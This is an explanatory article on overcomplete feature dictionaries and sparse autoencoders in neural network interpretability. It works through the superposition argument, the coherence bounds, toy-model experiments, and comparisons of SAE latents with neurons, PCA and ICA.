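# Overcomplete Feature Dictionaries in Neural Network Interpretability: Why They Are Wider Than the Activations and What That Risks

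## Activation vectors, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

An overcomplete feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers use to describe a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The list has more directions than the activations have dimensions. For example, a layer that computes 512 numbers may get a dictionary of 4,096 or 131,072 directions. Researchers create the dictionary by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. They then inspect the directions one by one, hoping that each stands for something a person can recognise, such as a legal term or a closing parenthesis. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand.

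### Directions and codes

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one image is the *activation vector* $x$, and its length is the *activation dimension* $d$. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. Neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

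So they look for directions instead. Picture $x$ as a point in a space with $d$ axes, one for each number in the list. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. It may lie along an axis, in which case it is a single neuron, or point anywhere in between, in which case it is a pattern across many neurons. The working assumption is that a network represents a property of its input, such as being in Korean, by a direction, and that the activation vector reaches further along that direction when the property is more strongly present. A *feature* is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. (Many papers also use the word for whatever their autoencoder produces, which assumes the answer to a question that is still open.)

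A set of directions *spans* the space if weighted sums of them reach every point. A *basis* spans the space with exactly $d$ directions, so every point has exactly one set of weights. Adding another direction makes the set *overcomplete*, meaning it has more members than it needs to span the space, and the weights are no longer unique. Bricken et al. use the common phrase "overcomplete linear basis", which is strictly speaking a contradiction.

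Take a plane, so that $d = 2$, and three directions in it:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

The first two are a basis on their own. With only those two, the point (3, 4) is $3v_1 + 4v_2$ and nothing else. With $v_3$ in the set, the same point is also $5v_3$, and mixtures work too, because for any number $t$ whatever

$$(3 - 0.6t)\,v_1 + (4 - 0.8t)\,v_2 + t\,v_3 = (3, 4).$$

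Setting $t = 0$ gives the weights (3, 4, 0), $t = 5$ gives (0, 0, 5), $t = 2.5$ gives (1.5, 2, 2.5), and other values of $t$ give infinitely many more. A set of directions used this way is called a *dictionary*, and a list of weights is called a *code*. All these codes describe the point exactly, so we can't choose between them based on accuracy.

Sparsity favours the code (0, 0, 5), which has one nonzero weight, while (3, 4, 0) has two and all the others have three. The number of nonzero weights is called *L0*. The sum of the weights' absolute values, called *L1*, is easier to minimise and favours the same code here, since it is 5 for (0, 0, 5) and 7 for (3, 4, 0). But the sparsest code is not always unique. The point (2, 1) equals both $2v_1 + v_2$ and $1.25v_1 + 1.25v_3$, each with two nonzero weights. Whether the sparsest code is unique depends on the angles between the directions and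 on how sparse the code is.

### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

One can find the sparse code by eye for three directions in a plane, but finding it exactly for thousands of directions in hundreds of dimensions is NP-hard, as Bricken and colleagues point out. This means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. In practice, the directions are also unknown beforehand. A sparse autoencoder approximately solves both problems by learning a dictionary together with a quick rule for computing codes.

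An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input. The kind at issue here has one hidden layer. Its hidden units are the *latents*, their number $m$ is the *width* of the dictionary, and $m/d$ is the *expansion factor*. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

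The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of $d$ weights for each latent. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input, computes for each latent the weighted sum of what remains, and adds that latent's own bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$. Then comes the activation function. ReLU, the usual choice in the early work, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The code $z$ that results has $m$ entries, most of them zero if training has gone well. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's activation and adds everything up:

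$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_m v_m.$$

The directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts them, along with the encoder's weights and the biases, to make a loss small on average over a great many activation vectors (8 billion in *Towards Monosemanticity*):

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \big(|z_1| + \dots + |z_m|\big).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, and the researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$ to set the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Training leaves the network under study unchanged and requires no labels or list of concepts to look for. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same formulas in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and explained why the directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise,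 training could double the length of a direction and halve the latent's activation, which would halve the penalty on that latent without changing the reconstruction or increasing sparsity.

The three directions in the plane can serve as a small dictionary, with $d = 2$ and $m = 3$. Let the encoder's rows be the same three vectors (Cunningham's group tied the encoder and decoder in this way), and let $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero, $b_{\text{enc}} = (-3.5, -4.5, -0.5)$ and $\lambda = 1$. For the input (3, 4), the weighted sums are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding the biases gives −0.5, −0.5 and 4.5, which ReLU turns into the code (0, 0, 4.5). The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75.

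The reconstruction falls short of (3, 4), but no other code for this point has a lower loss. The exact code (0, 0, 5) has no error but a penalty of 5, and (3, 4, 0) has a penalty of 7. An L1 penalty increases with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it pulls every active latent towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this shrinkage as one reason to drop the penalty and use TopK, an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey introduced this rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and tried it on small image datasets. In the example, with $k = 1$ and no biases, TopK turns the sums 3, 4 and 5 into (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns (3, 4) exactly.

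Two later variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, an average of $k$ per input, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and zeroes the rest. A training penalty on the number of active latents keeps that number low. Plain TopK has two main settings, the width and $k$, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) treats those two as the controls of its autoencoders.

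Papers usually describe a trained autoencoder by its L0 and its *explained variance*. L0, also written $k$, is the average number of latents active on an input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than returning the mean every time. Some latents never, or almost never, activate. These *dead latents* make the real dictionary smaller than its nominal width. Bricken and colleagues saw latents die during training and periodically reset the dead latents' encoder weights to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

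### Why width without sparsity teaches nothing

An autoencoder whose hidden layer is narrower than its input has to compress the data, which forces it to learn some regularity in them. An autoencoder with an overcomplete hidden layer, one wider than the input, does not have to compress. Larochelle (2012) warns in the lecture slides *Autoencoders* that each unit of such a layer could simply copy a different component of the input.

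With ReLU, an autoencoder can copy its input by using two latents for each number, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, since any number $a$ equals ReLU($a$) − ReLU(−$a$). For the input (3, −4), the four latents would be 3, 0, 0 and 4, and the decoder would return 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, −1), with zero error. Copying an activation vector of 512 numbers takes 1,024 latents, and a dictionary of 4,096 has four times that many. Its explained variance would be 1, but its directions would be the original axes, each with a plus and a minus sign, so the latents would only repeat the neurons' activations.

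Any $d$ perpendicular directions, together with their opposites, copy the input as well as the original axes do. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) makes the general point that a code that uses many latents at once may reconstruct equally well after it is rotated, so its individual coordinates need not correspond to anything stable.

The copying solution uses about $d$ latents on every input, so a limit of 50 active latents when $d$ is 512 rules it out, unless the activation vectors are already almost zero on most axes. Under that limit, the error can be low only if each activation vector is close to a combination of at most 50 directions, chosen separately for each input from a shared dictionary. A low error is therefore evidence about the structure of the data, but it does not show that the directions are the network's features. For example,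 if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably tell them apart, however sparse the code. Zhao accordingly treats a trained dictionary as a proposal that still needs testing.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Discussions of dictionary width involve the activation dimension $d$, the number of neurons, the number of features $F$ and the width $m$ itself. The table shows these quantities for the 2023 papers. An MLP layer is a block of neurons inside a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The residual stream is the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output. Pythia-70M is a small open language model.

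| | MLP layer of a one-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | Residual stream of Pythia-70M (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension $d$ | 512 | 512 |
| Neurons | 512 | none, since the vector is a running total |
| Features $F$ | unknown | unknown |
| Width $m$ | 512 to 131,072, with 4,096 in the run studied most closely | a chosen multiple of 512, such as 1,024 |

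In an MLP layer, the number of neurons equals the number of dimensions of the activation vector, so it is easy to use "more features than neurons" and "more features than dimensions" interchangeably. Only the second phrase applies to the residual stream, because it has no neurons.

The difference between $F$, the number of features in the network, and $m$, the width of the dictionary, matters more. Researchers choose $m$, but they cannot directly measure $F$, if it is a definite number at all. The Anthropic team trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same layer, and these widths cannot all match the layer's number of features. Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for the unknown "ground truth" features and the dictionary entries. They state as a goal, rather than an assumption, that each of the network's features should have a dictionary entry close to it.

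### From images to language models

The method began in research on the brain, before it was used on neural networks. Horace Barlow had proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active at a time as possible. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned that idea into an objective function for photographs of natural scenes. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, small image patterns that together form the dictionary. They then minimised the squared error plus a sparseness penalty on the weights. The absolute value (the L1 penalty) was one of three penalties they tried. They had no encoder, so an optimisation procedure searched for the best weights for each patch with the basis functions held fixed, then adjusted the basis functions slightly to lower the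 average value of the objective.

After about 400,000 image presentations, most of the patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. The mean squared error was 10% of the image variance, an explained variance of about 0.9. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find perpendicular directions of greatest variation, does not produce such patterns on these images. Olshausen and Field also ran their method on artificial images composed from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they were not perpendicular to one another.

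The set that Olshausen and Field trained on natural scenes in 1996 had 192 functions for patches of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by pixel count, although later accounts, including *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, describe the model as having an overcomplete dictionary. Olshausen and Field stressed that their algorithm allowed for overcomplete sets, and they studied that case a year later in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). The paper defines an overcomplete code as one with more code elements than the input has effective dimensions. Because the functions in such a code overlap, making it sparse means using only those needed to represent a given image.

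Sparse dictionary learning was applied to language models much later. By 2021, Yun and co-workers had used it on the residual stream of one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of toy models of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They named dictionary learning as one way to recover the features. Several groups tried sparse autoencoders in response. The papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues followed in the autumn of 2023.

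Bricken's team first tried several of the classical methods but preferred an autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of activation vectors, where a separate search for each one would be slow. They also worried that the classical methods might be "too strong", recovering features that the model itself cannot read from its activation vectors. An encoder that consists of one matrix and a ReLU is about as powerful as a layer of the model, so the model could plausibly use whatever the encoder extracts.

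## The argument that a network holds more features than dimensions

If a network had at most $d$ features at a layer, $d$ directions would be enough to list them, and nobody would need a wider dictionary. The case for extra width is therefore a claim about the network. It has three premises:

1. At a given layer, the network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions, so $F > d$.
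2. It represents each of these properties by a direction of its own.
3. On any one input, only a few of the properties are present.

(1) and (2) alone imply that a complete list of the network's feature directions has more than $d$ entries. The sparsity in (3) explains how (1) and (2) can both hold in a network that works. More than $d$ directions cannot all be perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, so some overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up false signal, or *interference*, from the others. The interference is small when most features are absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this picture at length.

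### How many properties does a network track?

Elhage and colleagues support the count by noting that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. With minor towns, song titles and software libraries included, the total easily exceeds the few hundred or few thousand dimensions of a layer. But this total counts facts the model has learned, and a fact can be stored in the weights without having its own direction at any particular layer.

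The output end of a language model gives a firmer number. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation by comparing the last activation vector with one direction per token. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Liu and co-workers counted tokens as features in this way. They had found that the loss falls in proportion to 1/width in a toy model with heavily overlapping directions. Open language models came close to this, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. However, tokens are not concepts, and Liu's group did not measure the intermediate layers.

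One could also count features by training linear probes, which predict a named property from a weighted sum of the activations. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 probing study by Gurnee and co-workers that covered a little over a hundred properties, fewer than the 512 dimensions of even a small model like Pythia-70M. A longer list of successful probes would not establish that a network holds more features than dimensions, because probes can also succeed on properties the network doesn't use. Hänni and co-workers proved that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable, such as "in French and about chemistry". A thousand properties have 499,500 such pairs, and an untrained network uses none of them.

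The number of features also depends on how one divides up concepts. Elhage and colleagues discuss sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. Listing every combination, such as "red triangle" and "red square", gives sixteen features, while listing shapes and colours separately gives eight. If the network's vector for a red triangle is just the red vector plus the triangle vector, the longer list adds nothing. A sceptic could argue that because twenty yes-or-no attributes are enough to tell a million people apart, a network could represent many people without giving any of them a separate direction.

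A partial reply is that a code built from shared attributes becomes ambiguous when two items appear together, because a red triangle plus a blue square gives the same sum as a blue triangle plus a red square. A network that must hold two individuals in one vector therefore has some reason to give individuals their own directions. How often language models face that situation is an empirical question, and Elhage and colleagues set the problem aside. They also decline to commit to a definition of a feature. The definition they had in mind is roughly anything that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large model, so $F$ depends on how large a model one imagines.

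So $F$ may not be a definite number, but the argument requires only that $F > d$ under some reasonable way of counting. This is plausible for the middle layers of a language model, though the evidence is indirect. Polysemantic neurons, which prompted the idea, don't prove it, because perpendicular feature directions that are rotated relative to the neuron axes would produce them too.

### Directions, circles and curves

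The main reason to expect features to be directions is that neural networks consist largely of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can read a property in one step if the property lies along a direction. A transformer trained on Othello moves provided a test. Researchers could recover the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network, but linear probes failed. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Neel Nanda reports that linear probes succeed if they are trained to detect whether a square holds the current player's colour or the opponent's, rather than black or white. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, had made the risky prediction that a different choice of features might show the representation to be linear. The episode also shows how hard the premise is to refute, since one can always blame a failed probe on the wrong choice of features.

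Some representations do not look like single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a multi-dimensional feature as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. If the latitude and longitude of a place are independent, they are two ordinary features. A code with a separate axis for each breed of dog also splits, because no dog is of two breeds. A position on a circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other and both are usually nonzero.

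To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of trained sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months lay in calendar order around circles. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that both models use them for calendar arithmetic.

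Engels and colleagues revise the premise to allow for this. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of sparse features, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, and those subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. They still assume that the features far outnumber the dimensions, so the conclusion is unchanged. But features and latents no longer match one to one. To place a point on a circle with two latents, both must be active. The sparsity penalty is lower when many latents are spread around the circle, each covering its own stretch and active more or less alone, so one feature takes up many latents.

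Later work suggests that the weekday circle may not work as a continuous clock. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the weekday activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed at layer 2 and measured the effect on the rest of the network. Little changed near each weekday and a lot changed in between, so the output changed in steps. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day shift a weekday towards its neighbours, as one would expect if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it the same distance in a direction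 off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states. Prompts that express uncertainty about the day mostly move the activation toward or away from the center along that day's direction, rather than around the circle to the next day. This is about as consistent with seven ordinary directions sharing a plane as with one two-dimensional feature. If the weekdays are seven directions, the best-known counterexample to (2) is a small case of superposition. However, this is only one example, and Shi and colleagues also describe a counting task in which the representation is curved and the dictionary's entries split it into discrete pieces.

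A network could also do without directions altogether. Elhage and colleagues give a recipe for packing two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, into a single number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}.$$

With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, $t = 0.352$. The first decimal digit gives $x$ rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining digits give $y$ exactly. This method stores more properties than dimensions without overlapping directions, so a dictionary would be the wrong tool for finding them. It needs sudden jumps, which a ReLU network can only approximate with very steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues think networks are unlikely to use such schemes widely.

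### Room for directions that almost do not overlap

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if they may overlap a little. The overlap of two unit-length directions is their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The *coherence* of a set of directions, $\mu$, is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them.

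For a fixed tolerance $\mu$, the number of directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$. A standard probability estimate for random directions shows that at least $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ fit. Doubling the dimension squares this bound, so with a tolerance of 0.1 it rises from about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions to about 780 million in 8,192.

The overlap cannot be as small as one likes, however. Write the overlaps of $F$ directions into a square table with $F$ rows and columns, and ones on the diagonal. The table has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues and they add up to $F$, so the sum of their squares is at least $F^2/d$, the value when all $d$ are equal. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the table. The diagonal accounts for $F$ of it, and the rest is spread over $F(F-1)$ entries. The largest entry off the diagonal cannot be smaller than their root mean square,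 which gives the Welch bound:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{F-d}{d\,(F-1)}}.$$

For $d = 100$ and $F = 3{,}200$, the coherence is at least $\sqrt{3{,}100/319{,}900}$, or about 0.098. Adding more directions hardly raises this lower bound, which never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.1$. A particular set can have much higher coherence. Among 3,200 directions drawn at random, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.1, but the worst of the five million pairs overlaps by nearly 0.5.

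### Why few features may be active at once

Whether an overlap of 0.1 is harmless depends on how many features are active together. Suppose 20 of the 3,200 features are active, each with strength 1, and a readout takes the weighted sum along one feature's direction. For an active feature, the readout returns 1 plus the overlaps with the 19 others. With random directions, each overlap has a variance of $1/d = 0.01$, so the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{19 \times 0.01} \approx 0.44$. For an inactive feature, whose readout should be 0, the standard deviation is about 0.45.

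That noise is large compared with a signal of 1. If the readout counts a feature as present above 0.5, about 13% of the 3,180 absent features pass, giving some 400 false alarms alongside the 20 real features. With only two features active, the standard deviation of the interference falls to 0.14 and the expected number of false alarms is below one. More dimensions also reduce interference. With 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is only 0.07. But adding features increases interference even when their directions fit in the space. If the network represented another 3,200 features, as common as the first, 40 would be active at a time, and the standard deviation in 100 dimensions would rise to about 0.63.

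A better readout can tolerate more interference between features. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, so the two features point in opposite directions. A ReLU readout takes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ as the value of $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ as that of $f_2$. Both values are correct when neither feature is present ($h = 0$) or only one is ($h$ is 1 or −1). When both are present, they cancel, and the readout gives 0 for both.

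That happens with probability $p^2$, so the mean squared error for each feature is $p^2$. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$. The explained variance is therefore

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 0.99 for $p = 0.01$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A linear readout gains nothing from rarity. Its best explained variance is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. The covariance of the two is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for every $p$. A researcher who tested this network with a linear probe would conclude that half of each feature had been lost, although one ReLU recovers almost all of it.

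The alternative is to store $f_1$ perfectly and discard $f_2$. Always reading $f_2$ as 0 gives a mean squared error of $p$, while sharing gives a total error of $2p^2$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. For $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it.

The argument requires that few features are active at the same time, even if each is rarely active and their directions are well spaced. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions can be. If only one is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, they sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish that input from an input with no active features.

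Trained networks seem to have some features that are active on most inputs. Sparse autoencoders regularly produce *dense* latents, which activate very often. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of these are not accidents of training. When they removed the subspace that the dense latents occupy and trained new autoencoders on what remained, few dense latents appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the model's residual stream. Some dense latents track position in the text, others track part of speech, and others help regulate how spread out the model's predictions are.

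Dense features would interfere all the time if they shared dimensions. The simplest repair to the argument is to give each one its own dimension. If 100 of a layer's 512 dimensions went to dense features, the sparse ones would share the other 412, and the conclusion would hold as long as there were more than 412 of them. It would fail only if dense features took up most of the dimensions. Sun and Stolfo also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. Covering both ends of one axis takes two ReLU latents, as in an autoencoder that copies its input, so the dictionary has more entries than the network has directions.

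### Superposition in a trained toy network

The calculations so far show that a network can benefit when features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces this sharing. They generated lists of $F$ artificial features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A small network used a matrix $W$ to compress each list $f$ into $d$ numbers, then reconstructed it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

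One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. A version without the ReLU did the same however rare the features were. As the features became rarer, the ReLU network represented more than five. It first placed the less important features in opposite pairs like the one above, then used other arrangements as the features became rarer still.

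To see where the change happens, they went back to two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which the features were active from 100% down to 1%, training ten networks at each setting. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it opposite the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were abrupt, so they called this a phase change. They compared the losses of the three solutions and found that the boundaries are abrupt because the best solution switches suddenly as the settings vary. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved a version without biases exactly and found another regime. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them nearly the same weight, and so confuse them.

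Several groups replicated the basic results, though Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. More important for the argument, the experiment builds in all three premises. The artificial features outnumber the dimensions, each has a direction because a matrix does the compression, and the experimenters set the sparsity. The result supports the claim that these conditions lead to superposition, at least in very small networks, but it cannot show that language meets them. It is, in the paper's words, "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

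In one variation, when two features always occurred together and the network was short of dimensions, it stored their sum and discarded their difference. It therefore had one feature where a person would count two.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it holds, which takes more resources than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the two for yes-or-no features in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, and Shi and colleagues give the results in detail. If only a fixed number of features can be active at once, a network can store $F$ features in a number of dimensions that grows only with $\log F$, so the number of features it can store grows exponentially with $d$.

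For computing, they considered a network that takes in features and outputs $F'$ new ones, each the AND of a chosen pair. They asked how many bits the weights need if one architecture must be able to produce the outputs in any order by changing only its weights. There are $F'!$ orderings, so specifying one takes on the order of $F' \log F'$ bits. A fixed number of $d \times d$ weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, can store on the order of $d^2$ bits. The number of new features can therefore grow no faster than about $d^2/\log d$. For $d = 512$ that is roughly 29,000, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors that the theorem does not fix.

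This limit is far below an exponential, so room for 780 million directions does not mean that a network can use 780 million features. But it is far above 512, so the argument for $F > d$ still holds. Adler and Shavit constructed networks that nearly reach the limit when at most two inputs are active. The limit applies to an architecture that must handle the whole family of tasks, and a single task may need less.

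It is less clear whether training finds such computations. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks shared neurons between features and represented more features than they had neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a paper on networks that learn to compute ANDs, argues that tasks like this concern representation and involve largely trivial computation.

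Shi and colleagues describe later experiments with mixed results. Braun and co-workers trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and co-workers traced this advantage to an accidental linear mixing of the features in the target, and it vanished when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons for each. In these small networks, sparse features were not enough to make neurons share the work, and whether they did depended on the loss.

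### From "more than d" to a particular width

If all three premises hold, $m$ should be greater than $d$, but the argument doesn't establish by how much. Even if $F$ were known, $m = F$ would not necessarily be the right width, because a circle can take up many latents and a single dense direction can take up two. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live. Neither figure is a count of the model's features. The Gemma Scope paper makes the same point about its collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, noting that many of the latents probably overlap.

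The argument also concerns directions in the network, and leaves open whether training an autoencoder will find them. In another comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge report that a sparse autoencoder almost perfectly recovered the artificial features they had used to build a dataset. Their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained. They could check the autoencoder's answer on the artificial data against the features they had put in, but there is no such list for a language model.

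## Whether neurons or another complete basis would serve as well

Training a wide dictionary would be unnecessary if a smaller set of directions were just as easy to interpret. Candidates include the neurons of an MLP layer, the directions of greatest variance found by principal component analysis (PCA), and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the activations along them as close to statistically independent as possible. Each gives at most $d$ directions. In 2023, all three appeared harder to interpret than the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but work from 2026 has put that in doubt for neurons.

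### The comparisons of 2023

Bricken and colleagues had a human annotator rate neurons and latents from their one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The annotator rated separate bands of activation strength, so a unit couldn't score well on its strongest examples alone. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

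Cunningham and colleagues automated the rating. GPT-4 described each unit from passages on which it activates, for example as "legal terms and court case references". A language model then used the description to predict the unit's activation on other passages, and the unit's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They scored 150 units per method in the residual stream, using dictionaries with an expansion factor of only 2. On average the latents scored higher than random directions, the residual stream's own axes, PCA and ICA. But the first five latents at layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, which means that many of the descriptions predicted poorly. The advantage also shrank with depth. ICA scored about as well as the latents at layer 4, and in the final layer the latents scored only slightly higher.

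ICA reached that level with less data than PCA and the autoencoders, which were given equal amounts. Cunningham's group ran ICA on only about 4 million activation vectors because it converges slowly. The residual stream's axes were also a weak baseline, since they are not neurons and there was little reason to expect features to line up with them.

The same group tested whether latents isolate a behaviour better than principal components do. They used sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something, such as a snack that Alice gives to Bob. They ran the model on a version with a different recipient, copied some of the latent activations from that run into the original run, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the changed sentence. They needed fewer latents than principal components to get equally close. Autoencoders trained without a sparsity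 penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests it came from sparsity.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. Researchers had already catalogued its curve detectors neuron by neuron, but the catalogue had gaps. Gorton found latents that filled some of the gaps and others that split polysemantic neurons into more specific parts.

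### Mixed neurons without superposition

None of this shows that the networks had more features than dimensions, because neurons can also respond to unrelated things in a layer with exactly as many features as dimensions.

Take a layer with two numbers and two features, Korean text and HTTP requests, with directions

$$g_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad g_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Suppose Korean text has the direction $g_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and HTTP requests have the direction $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. These are perpendicular, because 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Korean text at strength 5 gives the activation vector (4, 3), and an HTTP request at strength 5 gives (−3, 4). The second neuron has activation 3 for Korean and 4 for HTTP, so viewed alone it appears to mix two unrelated things. The features still do not interfere, because the weighted sum along $g_1$ is 5 for the Korean text and 0 for the HTTP request.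 When both features are present, the vector is (1, 7), and the sums along $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both 5.

A rotation solves the problem here, and ICA can find it. If the features are rare and independent, most nonzero activation vectors lie on one of two lines. The readings along the original axes are dependent, because both are nonzero whenever either feature is present. They become independent once the axes line up with $g_1$ and $g_2$. PCA cannot find the rotation if both features vary equally, because then the variance is the same in every direction.

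The example needs negative numbers, and a neuron with a ReLU never outputs any. If two directions have no negative entries, their overlap is a sum of terms that are each zero or positive, so it can be zero only if no neuron takes part in both. Perpendicular features therefore cannot explain a mixed ReLU neuron, at least if the neurons are silent when no feature is present. But features do not have to be perpendicular to be fully recoverable. With directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both neurons respond to both features, and

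$$\frac{0.8\,n_1 - 0.6\,n_2}{0.28}$$

still gives the strength of the first feature exactly, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two neurons' activations. For (4, 3) it gives 5, and for (3, 4) it gives 0. The disadvantage is that this readout amplifies random noise about 3.6 times.

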